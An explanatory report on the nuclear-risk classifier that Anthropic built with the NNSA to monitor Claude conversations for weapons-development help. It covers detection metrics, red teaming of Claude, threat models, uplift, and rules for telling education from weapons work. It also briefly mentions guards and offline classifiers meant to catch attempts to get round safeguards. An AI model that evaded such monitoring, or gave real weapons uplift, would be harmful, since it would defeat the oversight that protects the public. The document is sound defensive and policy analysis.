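# Building indicator lists to detect conversations about nuclear weapons development in a language model

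## What an indicator list is for, and the case of Claude

Developers of language models forbid some uses of them, such as helping to build a nuclear weapon. To enforce that ban, a developer has to notice when someone breaks it. Nobody can read every conversation, so the developer writes a list of indicators and has a program check conversations against it. Each indicator is a feature of a conversation that raises the estimated probability that the conversation involves weapons work. One indicator alone proves little, just as a cough makes flu more likely but isn't enough to diagnose it.

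The best-documented list of this kind came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA gave it to Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, and Anthropic turned it into an automatic monitor, announced in August 2025. The list is not public, so outsiders know about it only from Anthropic's account and press reports.

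### Dual-use knowledge

Nuclear knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and military uses. In fission, a heavy nucleus splits and releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. Reactors and bombs both use this chain reaction, though a reactor keeps it steady to make heat and a bomb lets it grow rapidly, so a student who learns how a reactor works also learns some of the physics of a bomb. Doctors use radioactive isotopes, historians write about the Manhattan Project, and diplomats argue over how much uranium a country may enrich. All of them may have good reason to ask a language model about nuclear topics, so the subject of a conversation reveals little about its purpose.

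A developer therefore needs a written rule about purpose. Anthropic's usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), prohibits the development of nuclear weapons or their precursors. The same clause covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and it bans making any of these weapons, not discussing them. A conversation is concerning if it counts as possible help with nuclear weapons development under the developer's rule, and benign if the rule allows it, as with reactor coursework, nuclear medicine, history or policy.

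Much of this is true of chemistry and biology too, but the nuclear case is harder because governments keep the most dangerous knowledge secret. A company's staff may not be able to tell an alarming question from an ordinary one because they have never seen the information that would make it alarming. Anthropic says it went to the government instead of assessing the risk alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive.

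### The list, the classifier and the model's own refusals

An indicator list is a document that has no effect until someone applies it. Human reviewers could use it directly, and two companies could build quite different detectors from it.

A classifier is a model that labels or scores a conversation, here as concerning or benign. It reads the conversation but doesn't take part in it. Its quality depends on the indicator list and on how well the developer turned that list into something a machine can apply. If the list omits a sign of weapons work, a classifier that follows the list will probably miss it too.

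Refusals are a separate safeguard. Developers train models like Claude to refuse certain requests, and the model itself decides during the conversation whether to do so. A refusal stops one answer but does not by itself alert anyone at the company. If the model misjudges a request and answers it, nothing in the conversation marks the mistake. A classifier can detect users the model refused, whom the company may want to watch for, as well as users the model should have refused.

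### The terms for measuring a detector

Spam filters do the same job on email, and Anthropic makes this comparison itself. Suppose a mailbox receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam. The filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and moves everything above 0.8 to the junk folder. It catches 90 of the spam messages and mistakenly moves 9 of the 900 genuine ones.

| Term | Meaning for nuclear conversations | In the mailbox |
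|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which the classifier flags a conversation | 0.8 |
| Detection rate | The share of concerning conversations that the classifier flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive | A benign conversation that the classifier flags | Each of the 9 genuine messages in the junk folder |
| Precision | The share of flagged conversations that are in fact concerning | 90 of 99, or about 91% |
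| Base rate | The share of all conversations examined that are concerning | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the mailbox owner lowers it to 0.5, the filter might catch 97 spam messages and flag 45 genuine ones. The detection rate would rise to 97%, and precision would fall to 97 of 142, about 68%.

The base rate is easier to overlook because it is a property of the mail, not the filter. Suppose the original filter, still with a threshold of 0.8, runs on a second mailbox where only 10 of 1,000 messages are spam. It still catches nine in ten spam messages, which is 9, and still misfiles 1% of genuine mail, which is now about 10 messages. More than half of the junk folder is then genuine mail, even though the filter is the same. Anthropic reports that nuclear conversations are rare, and the concerning ones are presumably a small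 part of them, so a detector for weapons work has to cope with a base rate far below the second mailbox's 1%.

### From red teaming to a classifier, April 2024 to August 2025

The project began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately trying to make it do what it should not. They wanted to find out whether people could use the model for harmful ends such as developing a weapon. Axios made the project public in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (14 November 2024). The testers worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

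The pilot was to run through February 2025 and include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The work started about six months before President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings, so the memorandum cannot have prompted it. Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary cooperation.

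After a year of red teaming to measure the risk, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard against it. The NNSA used what its testers had learned to give Anthropic a curated list of nuclear risk indicators, written at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic doesn't say when it received the list, but a year from April 2024 would put it in the spring of 2025 or a little later.

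Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then built the classifier from the list. To test it, they used examples that the NNSA supplied to generate synthetic prompts, which are test messages not taken from users. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response and repeated the cycle. In the published test, the classifier caught just under 95% of the concerning prompts.

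Anthropic also credits the Energy Department's national laboratories as co-developers, without specifying what they contributed. It is fairly clear who did the rest. The government supplied the knowledge of what to look for and checked the answers on synthetic prompts. Anthropic built the classifier, deployed it on real conversations and assessed its performance there. This matters for weighing the evidence, because the NNSA's published role in validation covers only the synthetic prompts, and every public claim about performance on real conversations is Anthropic's own.

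The announcement came on 21 August 2025, when the classifier was already running. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

### What Anthropic deployed

Anthropic published a short announcement and a longer technical account that day. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the classifier on Claude traffic as part of its broader system for identifying misuse. Only the technical account describes the classifier as "an experimental addition to our Safeguards framework, monitoring a percentage of Claude ...". Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that the classifier covered every conversation.

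Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* correctly reported that the classifier was running on "a limited amount" of traffic. Other outlets claimed more than Anthropic had. Semafor, in *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025), wrote that the classifier can block concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. That example is wrong, because Anthropic lists nuclear energy among the benign subjects that the indicators should not flag. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* for the trade publication Exchange Monitor, also wrote that Anthropic addresses concerning conversations by blocking them.

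Neither of Anthropic's two texts mentions blocking. They use the verbs "identify", "flag" and "monitor". The closest support for the press reports of blocking is the claim that the classifier can identify concerning queries in real time, along with the comparison to a spam filter, which does move mail out of sight. But a real-time score only makes blocking possible, and someone still has to connect the score to an action.

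Other details in the technical account also suggest that the classifier monitors conversations rather than blocking them. It examined only a percentage of traffic, and a blocking system that did this would stop a question in one conversation and let the same question through in the next. Anthropic also describes a further review of flagged conversations, which cleared some that were only about current events, but does not mention the classifier cutting off any users.

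Anthropic describes blocking more plainly elsewhere. Its document on ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection for more capable models, lists "real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern" and, separately, more powerful offline classifiers that look for attempts to get round the guards. Nothing the company has published supports the claim that the nuclear classifier is used for blocking, though Anthropic could have connected it to some form of intervention without saying so.

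A smaller exaggeration appears in TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke*, which reported that Anthropic claimed the classifier was already catching real-world misuse attempts. Anthropic did write that the classifier had caught concerning content once deployed, but its one example was of its own red teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts as routine testing and did not know the classifier was running. This is decent evidence that the classifier worked on live traffic, but Anthropic has not described a case of a user trying to build a weapon.

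### What has changed since August 2025

Nothing published since then appears to change that status. Anthropic has not announced that the classifier now covers all traffic, that it blocks conversations, or that the company has withdrawn it. Anthropic also has not disclosed what percentage of traffic the classifier covers.

The company's later documents treat nuclear risk differently from chemical and biological risk. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic states that the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main framework for catastrophic risks, cover chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear threats come under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to meet a California law, SB 53. Anthropic says this second framework covers how it assesses and mitigates nuclear threats, among others, but that description is too general to show what this classifier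 does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists real-time classifier guards among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its table of contents has no section on nuclear risk, but this is not a sign that the monitor is gone, since a system card mostly reports on one model and the monitor scans traffic.

The partnership is less certain to continue than the classifier. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over whether the military could use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with a phase-out period. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026,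 *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). No public outcome of that review mentions the classifier. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own traffic, so ending federal use of Claude would not switch it off. But the government might then stop supplying revised indicators and checking the labels, and a list that nobody updates will presumably get worse as models and users change.

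Two further signs suggest that work on this subject is continuing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also has a programme in the field, described in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, but its newsroom contains only one item, the Axios story of August 2025. The Forum releases material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it, to avoid spreading dangerous information, so the lack of other items is weak evidence either way.

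A developer who wants to do what Anthropic and the NNSA did first has to choose which nuclear risk to watch for, and then write the rule that separates education from weapons work. The indicators come next, because they can only be interpreted using that rule. The developer then builds the classifier, tests it, and decides what happens to the conversations it flags.

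## Deciding which nuclear risk to watch for

A developer has to decide whose nuclear weapons work it hopes to detect before listing the signs, because different actors would ask a language model different questions. A lone enthusiast might try to sketch a bomb design, a terrorist group might look for material to steal, and a government might want to speed up a secret programme.

Developers describe the risk they want to watch for in a threat model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". A useful threat model for nuclear weapons identifies the user, the obstacles that user faces, and which of those obstacles a language model could lower.

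Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under that policy in February, explains how the company chooses which threats to study most closely. The company gives priority to threats that combine large possible damage with a high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to the danger that other technologies already pose. It also checks each threat against history, and ranks rare kinds of attack lower unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Where early warning signs are hard to get, it puts more weight on prevention.

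Nuclear weapons are hard to assess under these criteria. The damage could be enormous, but only nine states have the weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Whether AI adds much to the danger depends on what has stopped other states and terrorist groups from building them.

### Who the user might be

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes two kinds of user in threat models that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. One is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The other is a moderately resourced state programme, which a model might help by proposing new designs, speeding up existing processes or removing technical barriers. In both cases, Anthropic was mainly interested in help with long, multi-step tasks rather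 than single dangerous answers.

Anthropic measured that help against what people could have done with the tools available in 2023. Researchers call the difference uplift. A model gives almost no uplift when it repeats a fact that anyone can find in an encyclopedia, however alarming the fact sounds.

When Anthropic announced the classifier, Axios described a different threat, a spy probing Claude for secrets about weapons development. A spy wants information the model already has, whereas someone building a weapon wants help with a task. A spy could extract a secret from the public version of Claude only if the secret had somehow got into its training data. The top secret environments where the NNSA tests Claude might offer more, since a model there could be given classified documents. But separating weapons questions from benign ones, as the classifier does, is a task for public traffic.

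State programmes are probably the hardest users to catch. Their staff can run an openly released model on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. If they use a commercial model, their questions may look like ordinary civil engineering. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes hedging, in which a state builds advanced nuclear capability legally and puts off the decision to make weapons. An engineer in such a programme could honestly say the work is civilian.

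Anthropic sets a similar limit on its ASL-3 safeguards. They aim to resist persistent attempts at misuse, but Anthropic explicitly excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. A developer of a nuclear detector could reasonably make the same choice if it states the exclusion.

### Why material is usually the main obstacle

Anyone who wants to build a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a fast chain reaction. They also need a place to work, money, and people who know how to build one.

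Nuclear material is usually the hardest thing to get. As Allison and Herzog explain, enriching uranium or separating plutonium requires large, visible plants or gives off detectable emissions, so inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing. Turning the material into a weapon can happen in a small laboratory and is much harder to observe. Governments have therefore concentrated on material for decades, to stop weapons programmes and to detect them early. This doesn't always work. International inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991.

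| Obstacle | For an individual or small group | For a state programme | What a language model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | No legal supply and no realistic way to produce it | Possible to produce, but the plants may attract attention | Little directly, though it might advise a state's engineers |
| Facilities | Large plants are out of reach, a small workshop is not | Mostly a matter of time and secrecy | Little |
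| Money | Usually short | Usually available | Some savings on expert labour |
| Knowledge | Mostly missing, especially practical experience | Partly present among existing staff | The most, because a model can explain and advise |

A lack of nuclear material limits how much knowledge can help a group build a weapon. To take made-up numbers, suppose a small group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a language model doubles the chance of making the weapon work, the overall chance rises to 1 in 5,000. Even perfect expertise could not raise it above 1 in 1,000.

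A state might have a 50% chance of producing the material and a 90% chance of turning it into a weapon, or 45% overall. A model that raises the 90% to 95% gives far less help in relative terms, but it raises the overall chance to 47.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for the small group.

By these numbers, a model matters most to the users a company is least able to observe. The small group may still deserve most of the attention, partly because a company has some chance of noticing it. Also, if such a group did steal material, it would then lack the help that a model can provide.

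Allison and Herzog think AI could weaken the material obstacle as well as the knowledge one. They are particularly interested in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually learn by doing. They suggest that models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals might help less experienced staff do the work. They also suggest that models could guide decisions about producing material, which would matter more if it happened.

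Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery, who is more sceptical and thinks states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed the spread of earlier technologies. They answer that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so states probably have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations.

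The comparison with drone racers is weaker than it looks because they already had the skill the army needed. Someone good at using a chatbot does not have the skills a weapons programme needs, and the dispute is about whether the chatbot can supply them.

Allison and Herzog also built a formal model of the contest between hiding and detecting a weapons programme. It gives those who seek weapons a score P for their ability to evade detection, gives the rest of the world a score D for its ability to detect them, and takes the difference at each time t:

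RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is P minus D. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. Allison and Herzog chose these scores to fit the common view that detection is currently ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve as commercial AI improves, while D rises in occasional steps, often after a crisis. If P overtakes D, a secret programme becomes more likely to succeed. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organize the problem. It can be used to explore what would follow if AI helped weapons programmes quickly, but not to predict whether it will.

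### What follows for a detector that reads only text

A classifier can't detect whether a user has nuclear material. A hobbyist with no way to get any and a member of a group that has stolen some might type the same question, and both would get the same score. A flag therefore means that someone seems to be seeking help with weapons work, but it reveals little about how close that person is to having a weapon. Investigators would need other information to determine that.

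Satellites and inspectors are best at detecting the production of nuclear material and worst at detecting the later work of turning it into a weapon, which is also the stage where know-how matters most. Monitoring conversations with a language model might give some warning at that stage. It might also reveal an interest in obtaining material before there is anything for a satellite to photograph. Both depend on the people involved using a monitored model and revealing enough of their work to be detected.

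The threat model also affects what kind of indicator is useful. If the danger lies in long, multi-step tasks, as Anthropic assumed for Claude Opus 4, a developer needs indicators that describe a course of work, because a single question may reveal very little of it.

### What Anthropic has published about nuclear help

Testing a model is the obvious way to find out how much it helps, but Anthropic has published almost nothing about such tests for nuclear weapons. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relied on the NNSA, its formal partner since February 2024, two months before the red teaming began. Anthropic does not publish the results, and its own staff see only part of them because the NNSA, to protect sensitive information, shares "only high-level metrics and guidance".

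The nuclear part of that card is one paragraph long, and the biological part is about a dozen pages. In one biological trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, but the result was close enough to the limit that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

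That trial used small groups, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, as Anthropic acknowledges. But it had a comparison group, a measured result and a threshold. Outsiders have none of these for nuclear weapons, so they can't tell whether the NNSA found that Claude gave serious help, a little help or none. The NNSA later wrote a list of indicators, which suggests that it thought the risk worth watching, though a cautious agency might have done the same after finding nothing.

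Nuclear weapons have since become less prominent in Anthropic's documents. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The February 2026 version dropped the radiological and nuclear thresholds. Its closest threshold to nuclear work covers AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic says its evaluations for that threshold will focus on AI research for now. The February *Risk Report* has sections on two kinds of chemical and biological threat, sabotage by AI models and automated research, but none on nuclear weapons.

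The system card for Claude Opus 5 has no nuclear section, but it reports five automated biological evaluations. On one of them, a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic states that it did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons on this model, and it describes the monitoring and blocking it uses instead. Its summary for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 also describes protections against chemical and biological misuse.

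GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's policy makes no such commitment for the nuclear classifier.

Judging by the criteria in the *Risk Report*, one possible reason for the change is that nuclear terrorism has no precedent and nuclear material is hard to get, which limits what AI could add. Another is that Anthropic depends on the NNSA for its nuclear assessments and could not publish them anyway. Whatever the reason, the missing section is not evidence that the models are harmless.

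### Whether the detector is needed

In October 2025, WIRED reported a dispute over whether Anthropic's classifier was worth having. One critic was Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to a notice from the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater", meaning that it appears to protect people but doesn't. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot.

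She also objected to how the indicators were developed. If the NNSA tested a model that had not been trained on secret material, and its answers contained nothing dangerous, the likely explanation is that it lacked the data. The result would not show that the testers had asked the right questions, so indicators based on such tests would be insufficient.

Khlaaf's premise is probably right. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Nothing in that description suggests that the data includes classified material, apart from whatever may have leaked onto the web. The NNSA was also careful to keep its secrets from the company. Khlaaf is also right that a model's failure to answer is weak evidence of the quality of the questions.

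The indicators may still be good, because the NNSA's experts know what weapons work involves and could have written a list of worrying signs without talking to Claude. Anthropic says only that the red teaming informed the list. Nobody outside the project can check whether Claude's answers determined what went into it. If they did, the list would cover the subjects Claude knew about in 2024 and miss the rest, which would be a serious flaw.

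The claim that the classifier is moot is harder to defend, because a conversation can show signs of weapons work even if the model has nothing useful to offer. A model can also use information from outside its training, since users can give it their own documents and current models can search the web.

Khlaaf's argument also assumes that dangerous nuclear knowledge has to start out secret. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. So a combination of public sources can be sensitive even when each source is harmless, and a language model trained on those sources might produce such a combination.

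But Phillips did this as a student fifty years ago, using a university library and no AI, so a model that does it today may not add much. He also had only a design on paper and no fissile material, so he was still far from having a weapon.

A model could still help people with less training or patience than Phillips by combining public sources faster and answering follow-up questions. It would also make mistakes, which people who need that much help would struggle to spot. Anthropic makes a similar point about one of its biology tests, where an adversary could not have checked which of the model's answers were correct. Public sources therefore make the risk possible, so it isn't "moot", but they don't show that it is large. An uplift trial like the one for biology, with NNSA experts grading the answers, would be much better evidence, but Anthropic has published no such trial.

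Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, said in WIRED that the concern was worth taking seriously, but he wanted Anthropic to state the risk model behind it.

Anthropic's announcement supports his point. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI models might give users "dangerous technical knowledge in ways that could threaten national security", and that an overly permissive system could assist "bad actors". It did not say who these people are, what they lack or how Claude might supply it. It also described the NNSA's tests as covering "nuclear proliferation risks", a phrase that usually refers to states, although a monitor on a commercial chatbot is better suited to catching individuals.

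Secrecy explains only part of this vagueness. Anthropic has good reason not to say which gaps in knowledge hold people back, but its Opus 4 system card described two kinds of user and a measure of uplift without revealing anything sensitive. The same amount of detail about the classifier would let outsiders judge whether it suits the threat.

In its reply to WIRED, Anthropic said it builds safeguards ahead of future risks. This approach has some merit because models can improve faster than a company can build a detector. In the biological trial, the measured uplift was 1.53 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4, released only a few months later. The nuclear classifier took more than a year to go from the first red teaming to deployment. A developer that waited for proof of serious nuclear help before starting work on a detector would leave its models unmonitored for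 much of the time when monitoring mattered.

By itself, the reply would justify a safeguard against almost anything. It becomes a real argument only if the developer names the future ability it is worried about, so that someone can check whether models are approaching it and whether the detector would flag people using it.

The kind of statement Stephenson asked for can be short. For example, a company that monitors public chat traffic might say it is watching mainly for a person or small team with some technical training but no weapons experience, who works with the model over many conversations and gets practical help that they could not easily have got from public sources. State programmes would be a secondary target, since the company cannot see most of their work. The people compiling the indicators would then know to look for sustained practical work and give little weight to the mere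 mention of a bomb.

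## Telling nuclear education from weapons work

A threat statement describes the people a developer is worried about, but someone labelling a conversation sees only text. They need a written rule for deciding whether the text is concerning or benign. The rest of the project depends on that rule, because without it nobody can tell whether the classifier gave the right label.

### Why the same question can come from anyone

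Reactor engineering students, hospital physicists and arms control scholars all rely on the same dual-use physics, and new recruits to a weapons programme would probably learn it from the same textbooks.

Governments spread much of this knowledge deliberately. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared civil nuclear technology with other countries, and the Soviet Union had an equivalent. Both programmes also unintentionally spread knowledge useful for weapons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

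Two people can type the same question for opposite reasons. Many users never explain why they are asking, and a developer usually can't check the explanations that others give. Whoever labels the conversation has to infer the user's purpose from the rest of it, such as what the user asked earlier and what they want to do with the answer.

A basic question often gives no evidence of why someone is asking it. Suppose 100,000 people ask how fission releases energy, and one of them hopes to build a weapon. A rule that flags the question would catch that person but also flag the other 99,999. Without the rule, the person would be missed, but they could have found the same answer in a school textbook.

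### What a rule can judge

A rule can classify a conversation by its subject, how specific the request is, whether someone could use the answer in practice, and the user's stated or implied purpose. Developers tend to mix these criteria, but the criteria fail in different ways.

The subject of a conversation is the easiest feature to judge. A labeller who knows no physics can tell whether it is about nuclear weapons, and a simple program can roughly do the same. But filters based on subject flag lessons on Hiroshima and miss practical weapons work that looks like ordinary engineering.

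Specificity is a better guide to danger because a general explanation gives almost nobody a new ability, while making a complicated object requires exact values and instructions. But reactor engineers and the regulators who check their work also need exact values, and a beginner who wants a weapon will probably start with vague questions.

Usability is most closely tied to the harm. A list of the dates of every nuclear test in the 1950s is very specific, but it would not help anyone build a bomb. Judging usability is hard, though, because it requires knowing what a weapons programme lacks, and governments keep much of that secret. Usability also depends on the reader, since an explanation that is useless to a novice might save an experienced engineer a month, and on the model's answer as well as the request. If the model refuses, the user has gained nothing, but the request may still be worth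 noticing.

Developers mostly care about the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company takes action, including revoking access, when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. A rule based on purpose can separate a historian from a plotter who asks the same thing. It works badly when the user lies or gives no reason, and it can flag a joke or a line of fiction as a plan.

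### Five conversations under three rules

Some invented conversations show how much the choice matters:

- A student asks why splitting a heavy nucleus releases energy and wants help explaining it in a homework answer.
- A journalist asks what it would mean for a country in the news to expel nuclear inspectors, and how close experts think it is to having a bomb.
- A policy analyst asks how two arms control treaties differ in the way they count warheads.
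- An engineer who says she works at a civilian fuel plant asks for detailed help with making its enrichment process more efficient.
- A man writes that he wants to build a nuclear weapon and asks where he should start.

The subject rule would flag any conversation about nuclear weapons. The content rule, which combines specificity and usability, would flag requests for detailed, practical help that a weapons programme could use. The purpose rule would flag conversations with a stated or implied aim to get a weapon.

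| Conversation | Subject rule | Content rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student on fission | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Journalist on a crisis | Concerning | Benign | Benign |
| Analyst on treaty limits | Concerning | Benign | Benign |
| Engineer at a fuel plant | Benign | Concerning | Benign |
| Man who wants a weapon | Concerning | Benign | Concerning |

The rules assign the same label only in the student's case. Even there, the subject rule's label changes if he also asks why a reactor can't explode like a bomb, which is a standard question in an introductory course.

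A person can easily tell that the journalist and the analyst are not working on weapons. Such cases are harder for automatic systems, and Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

The engineer is a harder case. Enrichment makes fuel for power stations and can also make material for weapons, so the content rule correctly treats the help as useful to a weapons programme. The purpose rule correctly finds no sign of a weapon in what she wrote. But an engineer in one of the hedging states that Allison and Herzog describe could send exactly the same message, and no rule based only on this conversation can distinguish the two engineers.

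The content rule does not flag the man who says he wants a nuclear weapon, because he has asked for almost nothing. A developer that has decided to watch for people seeking nuclear weapons would look foolish if its rule missed him, even though he may be a bored teenager and the model would probably refuse him anyway.

### How developers word the ban

Published usage policies mostly forbid activities. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). It does not specify which technologies count as weapons development.

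Anthropic's wording used to be almost as general. Under the version that ConductAtlas recorded in April 2026, users could not "synthesize, or otherwise develop" nuclear weapons or their precursors. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, forbids users to design, produce, acquire, test or deploy nuclear weapons, or to plan their deployment. It also covers delivery mechanisms and "weapons-critical technology (such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design)".

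The longer clause is clearer about what worries Anthropic, but it makes the fuel engineer's position less clear. Device design belongs to weapons work, but enrichment also has a large civilian industry. Anthropic probably means enrichment for weapons, since the examples follow the word "including" in a sentence about weapons. However, a labeller who took the examples literally could mark every detailed conversation about enrichment as concerning. Elsewhere the policy states that its prohibitions do not categorically rule out any industry, provided that the use complies with the policy, but the labeller still has to decide whether the engineer's use complies.

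Anthropic could have settled whether its weapons rules cover nuclear education with an explicit exception. Its policy exempts authorized security research in the section on computer systems and allows for journalism in the section on surveillance. The weapons section has no such exception for coursework, nuclear medicine or civilian fuel, and neither does OpenAI's policy. A student can infer that homework is allowed because it does not develop a weapon, but a labeller working through thousands of conversations needs a written exception.

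Both policies also forbid legal weapons work. The NNSA's laboratories design nuclear weapons for the US government, and the policies' wording does not distinguish them from a terrorist group. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March, says that selected government customers may get different terms for uses such as foreign intelligence analysis, but that the ban on designing or using weapons remains. OpenAI says it may grant specific partners exceptions case by case. A developer therefore needs to specify whether "concerning" includes authorized government work, or whether that work belongs on a separate system with its own rules.

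A usage policy is too short to serve as the labelling rule, because it lists what users must not do and leaves the borderline cases to the company. Anthropic has described a longer document for biology, which it calls a constitution. This is a collection of rules that its biology classifier follows to tell restricted content from allowed content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company began with a very broad classifier so that it could release the Fable 5 model without a delay of weeks or months. It then rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic has not published an equivalent document for nuclear weapons.

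### When public facts add up to a secret

An indicator list should not simply exempt anything already public. When the US government classified the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips' design, it rejected the argument that repeating public facts does no harm. Two other episodes from the Cold War show why.

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired young physicists with no background in weapons to find out whether they could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that another, unknown country would get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, the physicists had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give hints through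 facial expressions.

They finished in 1967. Under US law, any weapons design information they created was secret from the moment it existed. The laboratory could disclose only that they had succeeded and had used no classified sources. When the Energy Department later released the reports, it withheld even the bibliography. Anyone could have read those publications in a library, but a list of the useful ones would have saved a weapons programme the work of finding them.

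The word "succeeded" overstates how certain it is that the design would have worked. One of the physicists, David Dobson, recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But two other reviewers, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, argued in a critique included in the original report that the physicists' confidence in their result was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, found no sign in the summary report that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. The government has redacted too much of the documents for outsiders to settle the matter.

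The result depended on the physicists as well as the public information they used. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that passing on understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints. The experiment is weak evidence that an ordinary person with a chatbot could design a bomb. It is stronger evidence that choosing and combining public facts is a valuable skill, and language models now do some of that work.

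The other episode reached a court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal judge to block publication. According to Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government argued that it could restrict even public information if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the country. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material.

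Warren sided with the government. He could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources, so his decision did not rest only on the assembly of public facts. But he added that Morland had needed expertise to recognize the relevant public facts and ask the right questions. As an example of what a skilled reader can do, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

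The magazine's editor wanted to show that secrecy did not protect the country and to help the public debate nuclear policy. Neither side claimed that the magazine wanted to build a bomb, so a purpose rule would have labelled the article benign. Warren applied something closer to a content rule, since he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details for that debate.

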